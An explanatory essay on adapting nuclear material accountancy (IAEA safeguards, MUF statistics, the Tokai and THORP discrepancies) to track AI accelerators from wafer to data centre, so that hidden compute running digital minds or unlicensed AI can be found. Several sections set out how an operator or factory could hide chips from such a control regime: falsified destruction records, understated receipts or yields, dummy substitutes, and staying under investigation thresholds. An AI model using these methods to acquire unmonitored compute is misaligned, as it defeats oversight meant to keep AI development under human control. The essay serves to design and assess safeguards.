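# Material accountancy of AI accelerators from fabrication to disposal

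## Nuclear material accountancy and the question of hidden AI hardware

Nuclear material accountancy is the bookkeeping that governments and inspectors use to keep track of uranium and plutonium. A plant's operator records what comes in, what goes out and what is on hand, and inspectors check those records against the material itself. The same method could in principle track AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI systems, from fabrication to disposal, but nobody has yet built such a system for them.

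One reason to keep account of AI accelerators is to help regulate digital minds, which are minds that run as software, whether AI systems or emulated human brains. A society that licenses people to run such minds, or caps their number, has to know whether hardware missing from its registers could be running more of them.

### Why a limit on minds becomes a question about hardware

The case for limits owes much to the researcher Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020), they imagined people who could have a baby every few minutes by putting garden debris into a reactor. Societies would surely restrict reproduction, they argued, because a few prolific parents could otherwise bankrupt any welfare system. Parents might have to post a bond large enough to cover their children's needs, or the state might issue reproductive permits by quota.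 If such rules would be acceptable for these people, similar rules may be acceptable for digital minds, which really would be able to reproduce that quickly.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively gave further reasons why society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware capable of housing digital minds, including privately owned computers. Anyone able to mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause could swamp a one-person-one-vote democracy, and a profit-seeking firm might create minds whose lives go badly. Their proposals fall well short of a detailed licensing law.

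A limit is hard to enforce because software can be copied exactly, quickly and at almost no cost. A regulator who deletes one unlicensed mind can't be sure that there isn't a copy on another disk. But a stored copy does nothing until a computer runs it, and computers are much harder to duplicate. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the same point about AI regulation generally, noting that people can share data, algorithms and trained models without using them up, whereas chips are physical objects from a very concentrated supply chain.

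Without accounting, a shortage of chips probably would not keep the number of digital minds down. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) gives median estimates in the low billions by 2050 and finds that hardware is unlikely to be the constraint at that scale. The estimates are speculative, with intervals several orders of magnitude wide, so they are more useful as a warning against relying on scarcity than as a forecast.

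Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a digital inspector could search a private machine and then discard its memories of everything except whether a crime was under way. This might do much to protect privacy, but any method of inspection requires somebody to know that the machine exists. The quantity of interest is therefore the hidden stock, meaning working accelerators that are outside the accounts. How many minds this stock could run depends on how much computation one mind needs, which is a separate and very uncertain matter.

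*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest set of chip-tracking provisions used here. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organisation, published the draft in November 2025. Under its terms, a coalition led by the United States and China would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and confine any large concentration of them to monitored facilities, to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans.

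The aim differs from capping digital minds, but the accounting problem is much the same. Scher and colleagues argue that danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world total. A register covering 99% of ten million chips would still miss 100,000. The danger from unlicensed minds also seems to depend on their absolute number.

### How nuclear safeguards work

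The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs an international system of checks called safeguards. The legal foundation for safeguards is the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. Every party to the treaty other than the five recognised nuclear-weapon states agrees to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, so that nobody diverts the material to weapons (IAEA, *Safeguards Glossary*, 2022).

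Accountancy begins with each state declaring how much nuclear material it has and where (Baker 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). The declared sites are divided into material balance areas for bookkeeping. An area might be a whole reactor or one part of a fuel factory. Its boundary must let the operator determine the quantity of material in every transfer across it and take an inventory of everything inside. Each area contains key measurement points, where material appears in a form that can be measured.

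The operator uses the recorded transfers to keep a running total of its material, called the book inventory. It also periodically counts and measures the material actually present to establish the physical inventory. According to *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026), the resulting report includes the material's type, quantity, location and form, and any changes since the previous report. Any difference between the book and physical inventories is called material unaccounted for (MUF), and may result from error, loss or diversion.

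Inspectors check the operator's figures by making their own measurements on site, verifying the layout of the facility and using surveillance. The IAEA then compares each state's reports with its inspectors' findings and with other information, such as trade data and news reports, and reaches a conclusion about the state roughly once a year. Krawec thinks the system works because of this cross-checking, which can expose a false entry in one source by comparing it with the others.

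In an equivalent system for chips, a data centre could be a material balance area, with its loading dock as a key measurement point. Krawec proposes a "Hardware Inventory Report" in which the operator confidentially lists hardware such as its chips, memory and networking equipment. Krawec rates the idea's present feasibility as low because it needs a central body with the power to compel such reports, and none exists.

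#### Counting items and measuring bulk

Nuclear accountants use two different methods, depending on the form of the material. Item accounting applies to distinct objects, such as fuel assemblies, that an inspector can identify and count. As long as each item stays intact, the books and the count should agree exactly, so if the books show 200 assemblies and the inspector finds 199, something is wrong.

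Powders, solutions and gases require bulk accounting, in which the operator weighs, samples and analyses the material. Every measurement carries some error, so a plant that handles plutonium in solution will almost never find exactly the amount recorded in its books, even if no plutonium has been taken. Inspectors have to judge whether a discrepancy is larger than measurement error would explain.

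Finished accelerators can be counted as individual items, which makes them considerably easier to account for than bulk nuclear material, some of which can evaporate or stick to the inside of pipes. Mistakes are still possible, since a clerk may enter the wrong number, or a dead chip or a dummy may be counted as a working one. Accounting is harder inside the factory, because the number of good chips produced from a given amount of silicon varies with yield, the share of chips that pass testing.

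#### Correctness and completeness

These checks mainly test correctness, meaning that declared items are as declared. A state can pass every test of correctness while running a secret plant elsewhere, so passing them does not establish completeness, meaning that nothing is undeclared.

The IAEA's earlier system concentrated on declared facilities and, according to Baker, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections. Governments responded by strengthening the system, and in 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol. Under this supplementary agreement, states also declare certain non-nuclear sites, and inspectors can investigate suspicious places much more easily. Many of the leads on such places come from national intelligence agencies, which use satellites and spies.

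Baker finds no known major failure where the strengthened system is in force. This is encouraging, but a secret programme that nobody detected would not appear in the record. Baker adds that there were at most a few known attempts at serious violation, so the record also covers few cases.

Hidden chips are mostly a problem of incomplete declarations. An inspector could match every serial number in every declared data centre and still learn nothing about an undeclared warehouse. Item accounting helps only indirectly, and only with chips that were recorded in the first place. If the accounts cover every chip from manufacture onward, any chip in that warehouse will be missing from its recorded location, and inspectors who find the discrepancy will know to look for it.

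### From wafer to server

An accelerator starts out as part of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon on which a factory prints the same circuit many times. The factory cuts the wafer into dies, each holding one copy of the circuit. A logic die does the arithmetic, but ordinary memory cannot supply it with data fast enough, so a packaging plant mounts it next to stacks of memory dies called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The accelerator is the resulting package of logic, memory and the base that connects them. Nvidia's H100 contains one logic die, and the later B200 contains two.

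The package then goes onto a circuit board, and several boards go into a server with ordinary processors and networking equipment. A server commonly holds eight accelerators. The servers go into racks in a data centre.

A single company in Taiwan manufactures nearly all AI chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Four large designers spent about $53 billion on accelerator components in 2025, by Epoch AI's count, which includes the logic die, packaging, high-bandwidth memory, substrate, board and final assembly but excludes the servers' other processors, the network switches and the cooling.

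The unit being counted changes over an accelerator's life. One wafer becomes dozens of dies, two dies may become one package, and eight packages go into one server, which a customs form may record as a single item. A repair shop can later take the server apart. The accounts have to convert one unit into another at each of these points, and an error or a theft can go unnoticed in the conversion.

### The H100-equivalent

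AI chips differ in how much computation they can do, so analysts usually convert chip counts into H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing capacity of an Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated shipments, divides a chip's peak rate of dense 8-bit operations (the rate without any speedup from skipping zeros) by the H100's. The rate for Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times the H100's, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

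Converting computing capacity into a number of H100s requires a consistent number format. An H100's rated peak is about 1,979 trillion dense operations a second (TFLOP/s) with 8-bit numbers and about 989 with 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI uses 8-bit figures, whereas the figures in the MIRI draft imply about 989 TFLOP/s per H100. The choice usually makes no difference, because other chips speed up by about the same factor with shorter numbers, so the ratio between chips stays the same. Mixing the two formats, however, produces the wrong count. Sixteen H100s, the most that the draft would allow together outside a monitored facility, perform about 31,700 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Dividing that by the 16-bit figure of 989 would count them as 32 H100s.

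The H100-equivalent has a more serious weakness here, because it measures only theoretical arithmetic speed, and running a large AI model also depends on memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reported in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. If digital minds need similar hardware resources to today's AI agents, a hidden stock of recent chips could run more of them than its H100-equivalent count suggests.

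### How far the comparison with uranium holds

Sastry and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium. Uranium passes through mining and enrichment to become reactor fuel or bomb material. Raw materials similarly pass through fabrication to become chips, which then train models that may be harmless or dangerous. Both routes are slow and expensive, and a regulator can measure progress along them. Chips look easier to control in one respect, because some steps in chipmaking depend on one company, while between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' control lists. Chips are also separate objects that can carry individual identifiers, unlike uranium powder.

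However, as Sastry and colleagues concede, a chip is less like uranium than like the centrifuge that enriches it, since the chip is where the process happens. Chip accountancy would therefore apply rules for material to a machine. Running an AI system does not use up the chip or leave a mark on it, so someone could remove a chip after one yearly inventory, run unlicensed systems on it for months and return it before the next, and the count would still balance.

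AI accelerators are also harder to detect than nuclear material. Uranium and plutonium are rare and emit radiation, which Baker says makes them unusually easy to track. Accelerators emit nothing that distinguishes them from other electronics, so border guards cannot scan a crate for them as they would for radioactive material, and many of the IAEA's measuring techniques do not apply. A large data centre draws a conspicuous amount of power, but a few servers do not, and chips in storage draw none.

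Chips also age much faster than plutonium-239, which has a half-life of about 24,000 years. Earlier generations were used to train the most advanced models for roughly four years, according to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*. A hidden stock could remain useful for longer, because outdated chips still work. Epoch AI thinks many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service. Better software also reduces the computation needed to train a model of a given ability, by about threefold each year according to an estimate cited by Scher and colleagues. If something similar holds for running minds, the same hidden chips could support more of them over time.

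Safeguards agreements bind states, and most nuclear material sits in a limited number of licensed plants, whereas accelerators are commercial goods that companies buy by the million. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the chips it makes with Google in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to about 2 million H100s. But some purchases are much smaller. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which a small firm or a rich individual could afford. Public sales estimates are far too coarse to show whether so few chips have gone missing, because most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central figure.

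Perhaps the deepest difference between nuclear material and AI hardware as targets of control is how much a violator can gain by copying. Bomb designs have leaked without undoing nonproliferation, because they are of little use without the material. But anyone who copies a trained model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, avoids the enormous computation needed to train it. Sastry and colleagues see this as a serious threat to any control regime that relies on hardware, since running a model takes far less computing power than training it. A digital mind stored as a copyable file would pose the same problem, and a hidden stock of accelerators much too small to create one might be more than enough to run it.

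## The balance equation and what missing material means

Nuclear accountants work out material unaccounted for (MUF) separately for each material balance area, every time the operator takes a physical inventory:

MUF = opening inventory + receipts − removals − closing inventory

The opening inventory is the quantity the operator found at the previous stocktake. Receipts are everything that has entered the area since then, and removals are everything that has left it, including waste and known losses. The opening inventory plus receipts minus removals is the book inventory. The closing inventory is the quantity the operator finds at the current stocktake, and it becomes the opening inventory for the next period.

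Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and has 380 kg at the end. Its book inventory is 400 kg, so its material unaccounted for (MUF) is 20 kg. A positive MUF means an apparent loss and a negative one an apparent gain. Because measurement errors fall in both directions, a plant with well-calibrated instruments and no diversion should report gains about as often as losses.

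Material can also go missing between two areas. The shipper-receiver difference is the quantity that the sender states minus the quantity that the recipient measures. In an example from the IAEA's glossary, a sender records 100 kg of uranium oxide in a drum and the recipient measures 95 kg, so the difference is 5 kg. At a reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent reactor fuel to extract its plutonium, the sender's figure is an estimate. Nobody can weigh the plutonium inside a spent fuel rod, so accountants calculate it from records of how long and at what power the reactor ran. The plant can first measure the plutonium after the fuel has dissolved.

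### How the errors add up

Each term in the equation carries a measurement error. If the four errors are independent, their variances add:

σ² = σ²(opening) + σ²(receipts) + σ²(removals) + σ²(closing)

Here σ is the standard deviation of MUF. When nobody has taken anything, MUF should fall within one σ of zero about two-thirds of the time, and within two σ about 95% of the time.

The size of σ depends heavily on whether the errors are random or systematic. Random error varies from one measurement to the next, as when a scale reads a little high on one batch and a little low on another. Systematic error stays the same over a series of measurements, as when a scale is miscalibrated.

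A plant might measure 8 tonnes of plutonium a year in 400 batches of 20 kg. A random error of 1% is 0.2 kg per batch. These errors partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of the number of batches, to 0.2 × √400 = 4 kg. A systematic error of 1% is also 0.2 kg per batch, but it always has the same sign, so the total is 0.2 × 400 = 80 kg. If the plant processes twice as many batches, the random total rises to about 5.7 kg and the systematic total to 160 kg.

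Repeating the measurements does little to reduce the error in a large plant's material balance, because repetition doesn't remove bias. The operator can measure a reference sample of known content and correct for the bias this reveals, but some unknown bias always remains.

The IAEA publishes the uncertainty it expects when an operator closes a balance, expressed as a relative standard deviation. The figures, which come from operating experience in the 1970s, are 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for making plutonium fuel and 1% for plutonium reprocessing. They are higher for separate stores of scrap (4%) and waste (25%), where the material is impure and unevenly mixed.

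### Setting the alarm

An inspector usually decides whether a positive MUF is too large to attribute to measurement error by setting a threshold in advance and raising an alarm when MUF exceeds it.

We assume that MUF follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and, if nobody has diverted anything, a mean of zero. The inspector chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate and sets the threshold at zσ, the value that MUF would exceed at that rate without any diversion. For a rate of 5%, z is 1.645.

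Now suppose someone diverts an amount M and the books still show it as present. The distribution keeps its shape, but its mean moves from zero to M. The chance that MUF exceeds the threshold is then

detection probability = Φ(M/σ − z)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, meaning the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. A 95% chance of detection requires M/σ − z to equal 1.645. With z also at 1.645, M has to be 3.29σ.

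For a reprocessing plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, the IAEA's 1% figure gives a σ of 80 kg. The alarm threshold is about 132 kg, and the smallest diversion the test detects 95% of the time is about 263 kg. The IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium, roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, is 8 kg.

A diversion of 8 kg would set off this alarm about 6% of the time, barely above the 5% false alarm rate. Even a diversion of 80 kg would go undetected about three times in four. To detect 8 kg reliably with one yearly balance, the plant would need a σ of about 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of its throughput.

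Accepting more false alarms would lower the threshold, but each one can lead to shutting down a plant and accusing a government of something it didn't do. The IAEA generally sets the false-alarm rate low, and gives 1% as an example. At 1%, the smallest diversion the test can reliably detect rises to about 318 kg.

### Miller's critique and the replies to it

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this argument in a 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, a Washington group. Lyman (2005) restated it in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* and examined what had changed since. Miller had calculated that annual accounting at Rokkasho, a large Japanese reprocessing plant, could reliably detect only diversions above 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities. The IAEA's goal was to detect the loss of one significant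 quantity of separated plutonium within a month.

The IAEA knew about the gap. It had used the same 3.29σ formula to set a more modest target, based on what measurements could achieve. The safeguards criteria it issued in 1991 no longer mentioned that target. Some saw this as a tightening of standards, but Lyman suggests it may also have hidden how poorly conventional accounting performed.

One reply to Miller is to close the balance more often. In near-real-time accountancy, the operator keeps detailed running records and estimates the material inside the equipment without emptying it. The plant in the example handles about 154 kg a week. If the uncertainty on a weekly balance is also 1%, σ is about 1.5 kg and the smallest reliably detectable loss is about 5 kg. Fifty-two tests a year at a 5% false-alarm rate would produce two or three false alarms, so the inspector has to raise the threshold.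 Raising it enough to keep the chance of any false alarm in the year to 5% increases the detectable loss to about 7 kg, still just under a significant quantity.

This works against an abrupt diversion, in which someone takes the whole amount at once. Someone who instead took 150 g a week would have about 8 kg after a year, and each weekly loss would be about a tenth of σ, far too small to notice.

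Inspectors can look for slow losses by adding up successive balances. The total is called cumulative MUF. The closing inventory of one week is the opening inventory of the next, so any error in measuring it cancels out of the sum. Errors in receipts and removals do not cancel. If they were independent from week to week, σ for the year would be about 11 kg, and the test would detect a slow diversion of 8 kg about 18% of the time. If the same bias persisted all year, σ would return to 80 kg, and weekly accounting would not improve detection of a slow diversion. Real plants probably fall between these cases.

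A sequential test updates a running score after every balance, so it can catch a moderate loss before the year ends. In a common version, called CUSUM, the inspector divides each week's MUF by σ, subtracts an allowance of 0.5 and adds the result to the score, resetting the score to zero whenever it turns negative. An alarm sounds when the score passes 5. A thief who took 1.5 kg a week would set it off after about ten weeks, with roughly 15 kg gone. At 150 g a week, the loss is smaller than the allowance, so the score keeps falling back to zero. The test also can't distinguish steady theft from a steady bias in the instruments.

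Weekly accounting is also difficult in practice because, according to Lyman, a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, including cleaning out the equipment. The operator therefore has to measure material while the plant is running, and errors in those measurements reduce the benefit.

Another reply is that inspectors do not rely on accounting alone. They also seal containers and put cameras where someone might remove material. A seal gives evidence of whether anyone has opened a container, and it does not become less reliable as the plant processes more plutonium. But seals and cameras cannot measure how much material is missing. If a camera fails or a seal breaks, inspectors have to measure the material again, with the errors that involves.

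Miller's arithmetic has held up well. The IAEA's expected uncertainty for plutonium reprocessing was 1% in 1990 and was still 1% in the glossary's 2022 edition. It is harder to judge whether safeguards at these plants are therefore ineffective, because that depends on how much the seals and cameras add, which nobody can calculate as neatly as σ. A government might also hesitate to steal 80 kg if it faced a one-in-four chance of an alarm. The elaborate system at Rokkasho did not reassure Lyman. Its designers said the most important factor in their success was open cooperation between the IAEA, the state and the operator, which a state diverting plutonium would be unlikely to offer. Lyman had also seen no report claiming that the system could meet the IAEA's detection goals.

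### What the missing plutonium turned out to be

A plant at Tokai, Japan, that made reactor fuel from mixed uranium and plutonium oxides started up in 1988 and soon began to lose track of plutonium. By 1994 its MUF had reached about 69 kg, more than eight significant quantities. Officials said the plutonium had settled as dust inside 17 glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handle dangerous material (Nuclear Monitor, *PU no longer unaccounted for?*, 1994). Accountants call such material hold-up. A spokesman for the operator admitted that nobody had expected so much plutonium to stick.

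The explanation was plausible but difficult to confirm. Instruments outside the glove boxes could measure the dust only to within about 15%, or roughly 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out the theft of enough material for a bomb on those measurements alone. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the boxes open, but the operator refused. Lyman says the dispute stayed unresolved until the Nuclear Control Institute made it public in 1994. The operator then spent $100 million to remove and clean old glove boxes and install new ones, and announced in November 1996 that MUF was below 10 kg.

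In January 2003, Japan disclosed a separate discrepancy at the Tokai reprocessing plant, which had measured 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than reactor operators were estimated to have sent it. The cumulative shipper-receiver difference was nearly 3%. According to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003), the government later traced 106 kg to highly radioactive liquid waste and attributed another 29 kg to short-lived isotopes. Lyman adds that the revised account attributed 12 kg to discarded fuel cladding and left 59 kg as the actual discrepancy.

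The ministry blamed the difficulty of estimating how much plutonium a reactor produces. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reported that the IAEA agreed the plant had measured its material incorrectly in the past, but said it remained confident that nobody had diverted any. The IAEA is probably right, since it had its own verification data and had agreed with Japan in 1996 on sampling the waste. But Lyman questions how anyone could derive such precise figures from waste that is so hard to measure. The remaining 59 kg is also still about seven significant quantities.

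The discrepancy at THORP, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England, had a different cause. The plant dissolved spent fuel in acid and sent the liquid to one of two accountancy tanks, which hung from weighing devices so that the operator could measure the contents accurately. In early 2005 the tanks were receiving noticeably less uranium and plutonium than expected from the reactor records, and the gap was growing. Staff at first suspected a calculation error, according to *The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant at Sellafield* (Burrows, Phillips and Milliken, 2006), a paper by engineers from the operator's group of companies. By late March, repeated checks had convinced them that the difference was real.

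A camera inspection in April found the missing liquid on the floor of a sealed concrete cell. A pipe feeding one of the tanks had broken, and 83,000 litres had escaped, containing 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium, according to Livens and Bodel's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*. Lyman had earlier put the plutonium at 190 kg. None of the liquid had left the building, and the operator later recovered it.

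The leak had gone unnoticed for at least eight months. A float in the level sensor had stuck, and a sample from the cell in August 2004 contained 50 g of uranium per litre, but nobody acted on the result. Material accounting revealed the leak that these safety systems had missed, although its purpose was to check compliance with non-proliferation commitments. Its figures could take more than a month to produce after each processing campaign.

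Accounting also helped cause the accident. Burrows and colleagues explain that the pipe broke from metal fatigue because the hanging tank swayed whenever operators stirred it. From 1996, they had stirred the tanks for longer, and when the tanks were only partly full, to see whether this would make the plutonium measurements more accurate.

THORP is also relevant to the reply to Miller. Lyman notes that the operator and European inspectors had described near-real-time accountancy there as fully operational in 2001. After the leak, the operator said that its accounts were not designed to track material in near real time. Lyman also found no sign that the European inspectors, who had their own access to the plant's data, noticed the loss any sooner.

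There is no evidence of theft in any of these cases, but not all of them were measurement error. The dust at the fuel plant and the liquid at THORP contained plutonium that was in the wrong place. Investigators could estimate from the accounts how much to look for, but someone had to open a glove box or lower a camera into a cell to find out what had happened.

### One missing chip

The arithmetic is much easier with AI accelerators. A hypothetical data centre opens the year with 20,000 chips and receives 4,096 more. It sells 960 to another operator and records 64 as broken and destroyed, making 1,024 removals. The book inventory is therefore 23,072. At the end of the year, staff scan every chip and find 23,071, so the material unaccounted for (MUF) is one chip.

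For plutonium, a gap of one part in 23,000 would be within measurement error. Staff count chips as whole objects, so the measurement error, σ, is zero. The alarm threshold is therefore also zero, and one missing chip is a finding. The IAEA likewise applies its statistical tests only to areas that handle bulk material.

Investigating a loss is also easier if each chip has its own serial number. Staff can compare the serial numbers in the books with those from the scan, see which chip is missing and check who last recorded it. Comparing only totals could miss a theft, because one stolen chip and one unrecorded delivery would cancel out. Slow theft is also harder to hide, because a thief who takes one chip a week leaves 52 missing serial numbers after a year, which instrument bias cannot explain.

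Some errors remain, including clerical ones. If a chip is on a lorry at midnight, for example, both sites may count it, or neither. The IAEA's definition of measurement error excludes such mistakes, so σ does not cover them. If clerks got one entry in a thousand wrong, the 5,120 movements in the example would produce about five discrepancies a year.

If a regulator ignored gaps of up to five chips a year at each of 1,000 data centres, 5,000 chips a year could disappear, and a thief who knew the rule could stay within it. Investigating every discrepancy would be safer, even though most would probably turn out to be paperwork errors.

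Errors of identity are harder to find because the count still balances. A thief might replace a working chip with a dead one, an empty package, or a cheaper model carrying the stolen chip's label. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem with dummy fuel assemblies. They also watch for borrowing, in which one plant lends material to another during an inspection. The IAEA counters this by inspecting several plants at about the same time. For chips, a central register could reveal the same serial number at two sites, unless someone had forged the labels. Inspectors who test only a sample of the installed chips may miss a few substitutes.

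An operator can also falsify the other terms of the equation. Nuclear inspectors call entries such as waste and losses "MUF tuners" when an operator can adjust them, if nobody verifies them, to bring MUF to a convenient value. In the data centre, the obvious candidate is the destruction record, which lists 64 chips. If 40 of those chips still work and the operator secretly sells those 40, the books and the count both still fall by 64, so MUF does not change.

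Understating receipts has a similar effect. If a supplier ships 4,104 chips and the data centre records only 4,096, the data centre can hide the other eight without creating a discrepancy in its own balance. The shipper-receiver difference exposes this as long as the supplier's records are accurate. If the supplier also records 4,096, the difference is zero and doesn't reveal the missing eight.

The table compares how several events affect MUF with how they affect the hidden stock at the invented data centre, assuming its books are otherwise in order.

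| What happens | MUF | Added to hidden stock |
|---|---|---|
| A technician scraps a dead chip and forgets to record it | 1 | 0 |
| A thief takes one working chip | 1 | 1 |
| A thief takes eight working chips and leaves dummies that pass the count | 0 | 8 |
| The operator records 64 chips as destroyed and secretly sells the 40 that work | 0 | 40 |
| The operator keeps 500 working chips that were never in the books | 0 | 500 |

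The last row is the most serious case. Those 500 chips do not appear in the opening inventory, receipts, removals or closing count, so the equation balances without them. It will balance next year too, because each opening inventory repeats the previous closing one. Better counting cannot correct the omission, for much the same reason that, as Baker found, inspections of declared nuclear sites repeatedly missed undeclared ones. To find the chips, an investigator needs evidence from outside the balance, such as a supplier's sales records, a tip from an employee or an estimate of how many chips manufacturers made before the accounts began.

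## Accounting for chips during manufacture

An accelerator can go unrecorded from the start only if someone at a factory leaves it out of the records. To prevent this, a regulator has to start counting while the silicon is still a wafer. Wafers are easy to count, but at first only the factory knows how many working chips they yield.

### From blank wafer to tested package

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all AI chips, using designs from firms such as Nvidia. An inspector can use item accounting at the start of the production line. Every blank wafer that enters should later be recorded as finished, scrapped, or still in process.

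The first count of working chips comes at wafer test, when a machine touches probes to each die and records whether it works. Some dies fail outright. Others have a few faulty circuits, which the designer can often switch off before selling the chip as a weaker model. A downgraded die then has to move from one product's account to another's. The factory can also write an identifier into each die at this stage.

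A saw then cuts the wafer into dies. The good dies go to a packaging plant or into storage, and the rest become scrap, though they look exactly like the good ones. Each of the two dies in Nvidia's B200 measures about 800 mm², the size of a large postage stamp.

The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from other companies, mainly SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. These companies also have yield losses, but they ship finished stacks, which both they and the recipient can count.

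TSMC's packaging process, called CoWoS, then joins the dies and the HBM. If the package fails its test, the dies and memory inside it are lost. Packages that pass go through final assembly and testing, then enter stock, where they may stay for some time. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s, successors to the H100, at the end of 2025.

A stocktake on any day would therefore find the same product as wafers, loose dies and packages. In its accounts of AI chip components, Epoch AI assumes that a logic wafer is finished about 10 weeks before the accelerator is sold and that packaging starts about 8 weeks before the sale. Nvidia publishes the value of its unfinished goods, $8.8 billion in January 2026, but not what share had reached packaging. Epoch AI assumes 70%, with a range of 55% to 82%. An inspector would need the actual share to close the balance.

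### Why yield is the weak term

Manufacturers rarely publish their yields, and outside estimates span wide ranges. In a study of what a B200 costs to make, Epoch AI estimated that 40% to 70% of dies are good, most likely 60%, and that 65% to 95% of packages survive CoWoS. Simpler, older types of package have higher yields, of 95% to 99%.

Suppose a factory processes 10,000 wafers with 60 candidate dies on each, roughly the number of B200-sized dies that fit on a 300 mm wafer. If 60% of the 600,000 candidates work but the factory reports 55%, it can write off 30,000 good dies as scrap.

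| | Actual | Reported | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate dies | 600,000 | 600,000 | 0 |
| Yield | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| Good dies | 360,000 | 330,000 | 30,000 |
| Two-die packages, if none fail | 180,000 | 165,000 | 15,000 |
| HBM stacks needed, at eight per package | 1,440,000 | 1,320,000 | 120,000 |

The material unaccounted for (MUF) is zero because the books list the missing dies as rejects. Some packages would fail, so at Epoch AI's packaging yields the factory would get about 9,750 to 14,250 accelerators. Even the lower number would be enough for 600 clusters of 16 chips, the largest size that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored if each chip counted as one H100. A B200 counts as more than one H100, so unmonitored clusters of B200s would have to be smaller.

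An outsider who knew only the number of wafers would have a less precise count than the plutonium accountants. Epoch AI's range for die yield has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, or 37,000 dies in this example. By the 3.29σ rule, the outsider could reliably detect a diversion only if it involved at least around 123,000 dies, a third of the factory's output.

Inspectors with access to the test records could do far better, provided the records had not been falsified. If each die had an independent 60% chance of working, chance would typically shift the number of working dies by only about 380. But the true yield differs between designs and usually rises as engineers find and remove causes of defects, so a factory can always offer a reason for a bad month. A persistent understatement of yield also accumulates, like the systematic errors at a plutonium plant. Understating yield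 by five percentage points hides three good dies on every wafer, however many wafers the factory makes.

Inspectors might try to check the yield figure against other products from the same line. When defects are scattered evenly, yield falls exponentially with die area. A yield of 60% on an 800 mm² die implies about 0.064 defects per square centimetre, and 55% implies about 0.075. On a 100 mm² phone chip, those rates would give yields of 93.8% and 92.8%. To tell 60% from 55%, the inspectors would have to know the phone chip's yield to well within one percentage point, and be sure that the large dies had no causes of failure that the small ones lacked.

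Chip designers already worry about unauthorised production. *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025) describes how a dishonest factory could use a customer's design to make extra chips and sell them on the black market. One proposed defence is hardware metering, in which chips leave the factory locked and the designer unlocks only those it has approved. According to *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* (2022), the industry has not fully adopted such methods because they would require new working practices, and many designers still have to trust the factory almost blindly. Metering would also do little to help a regulator if the designer and the factory colluded.

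### Counting the rejects

The most direct remedy is to require the factory to account for rejected dies as carefully as working ones. In the example, the factory has reported 270,000 rejects. If the 30,000 good dies are still among them, one reject in nine works, and an inspector who retested 26 chosen at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one good die. If the good dies have already been removed, a count of the scrap would come up 30,000 short.

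The factory could fill the gap with genuine scrap from an earlier batch. Inspectors would therefore need to control the rejects from wafer test until they had watched them being destroyed. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would treat defective AI chips as working ones until officials certify that they have been destroyed. If this rule applied to dies straight after wafer test, yield would no longer affect the material balance, because every candidate die would stay on the books until it was packaged or shredded.

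HBM provides a second check, because the 15,000 hidden packages would need 120,000 stacks of it. If the memory makers report their deliveries accurately and the packaging plant has to explain where each stack went, the plant cannot easily build 15,000 extra accelerators. The plant would also need enough time on the packaging line to process about 940 wafers, if each wafer holds about 16 B200s.

Neither check works if the packaging plant lies about its yield. Suppose the plant attempts 180,000 packages and 90% of them work, but it reports 85%. It can then keep 9,000 finished accelerators, and every die and memory stack in them has a proper delivery record. Only an inspection of the failed packages would reveal this, because the plant would have 9,000 fewer than it reported.

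Loose dies keep for years, so a thief who cannot get HBM now can also store them until it becomes available. Accounts that recorded only finished accelerators would miss these stored dies.

### A rough public balance

No outsider can run these checks on actual deliveries, but Epoch AI has built a rough public version covering Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. It estimates how many accelerators each company made and works backwards to the components they required. For logic wafers the calculation is

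wafers = accelerators ÷ (accelerators' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

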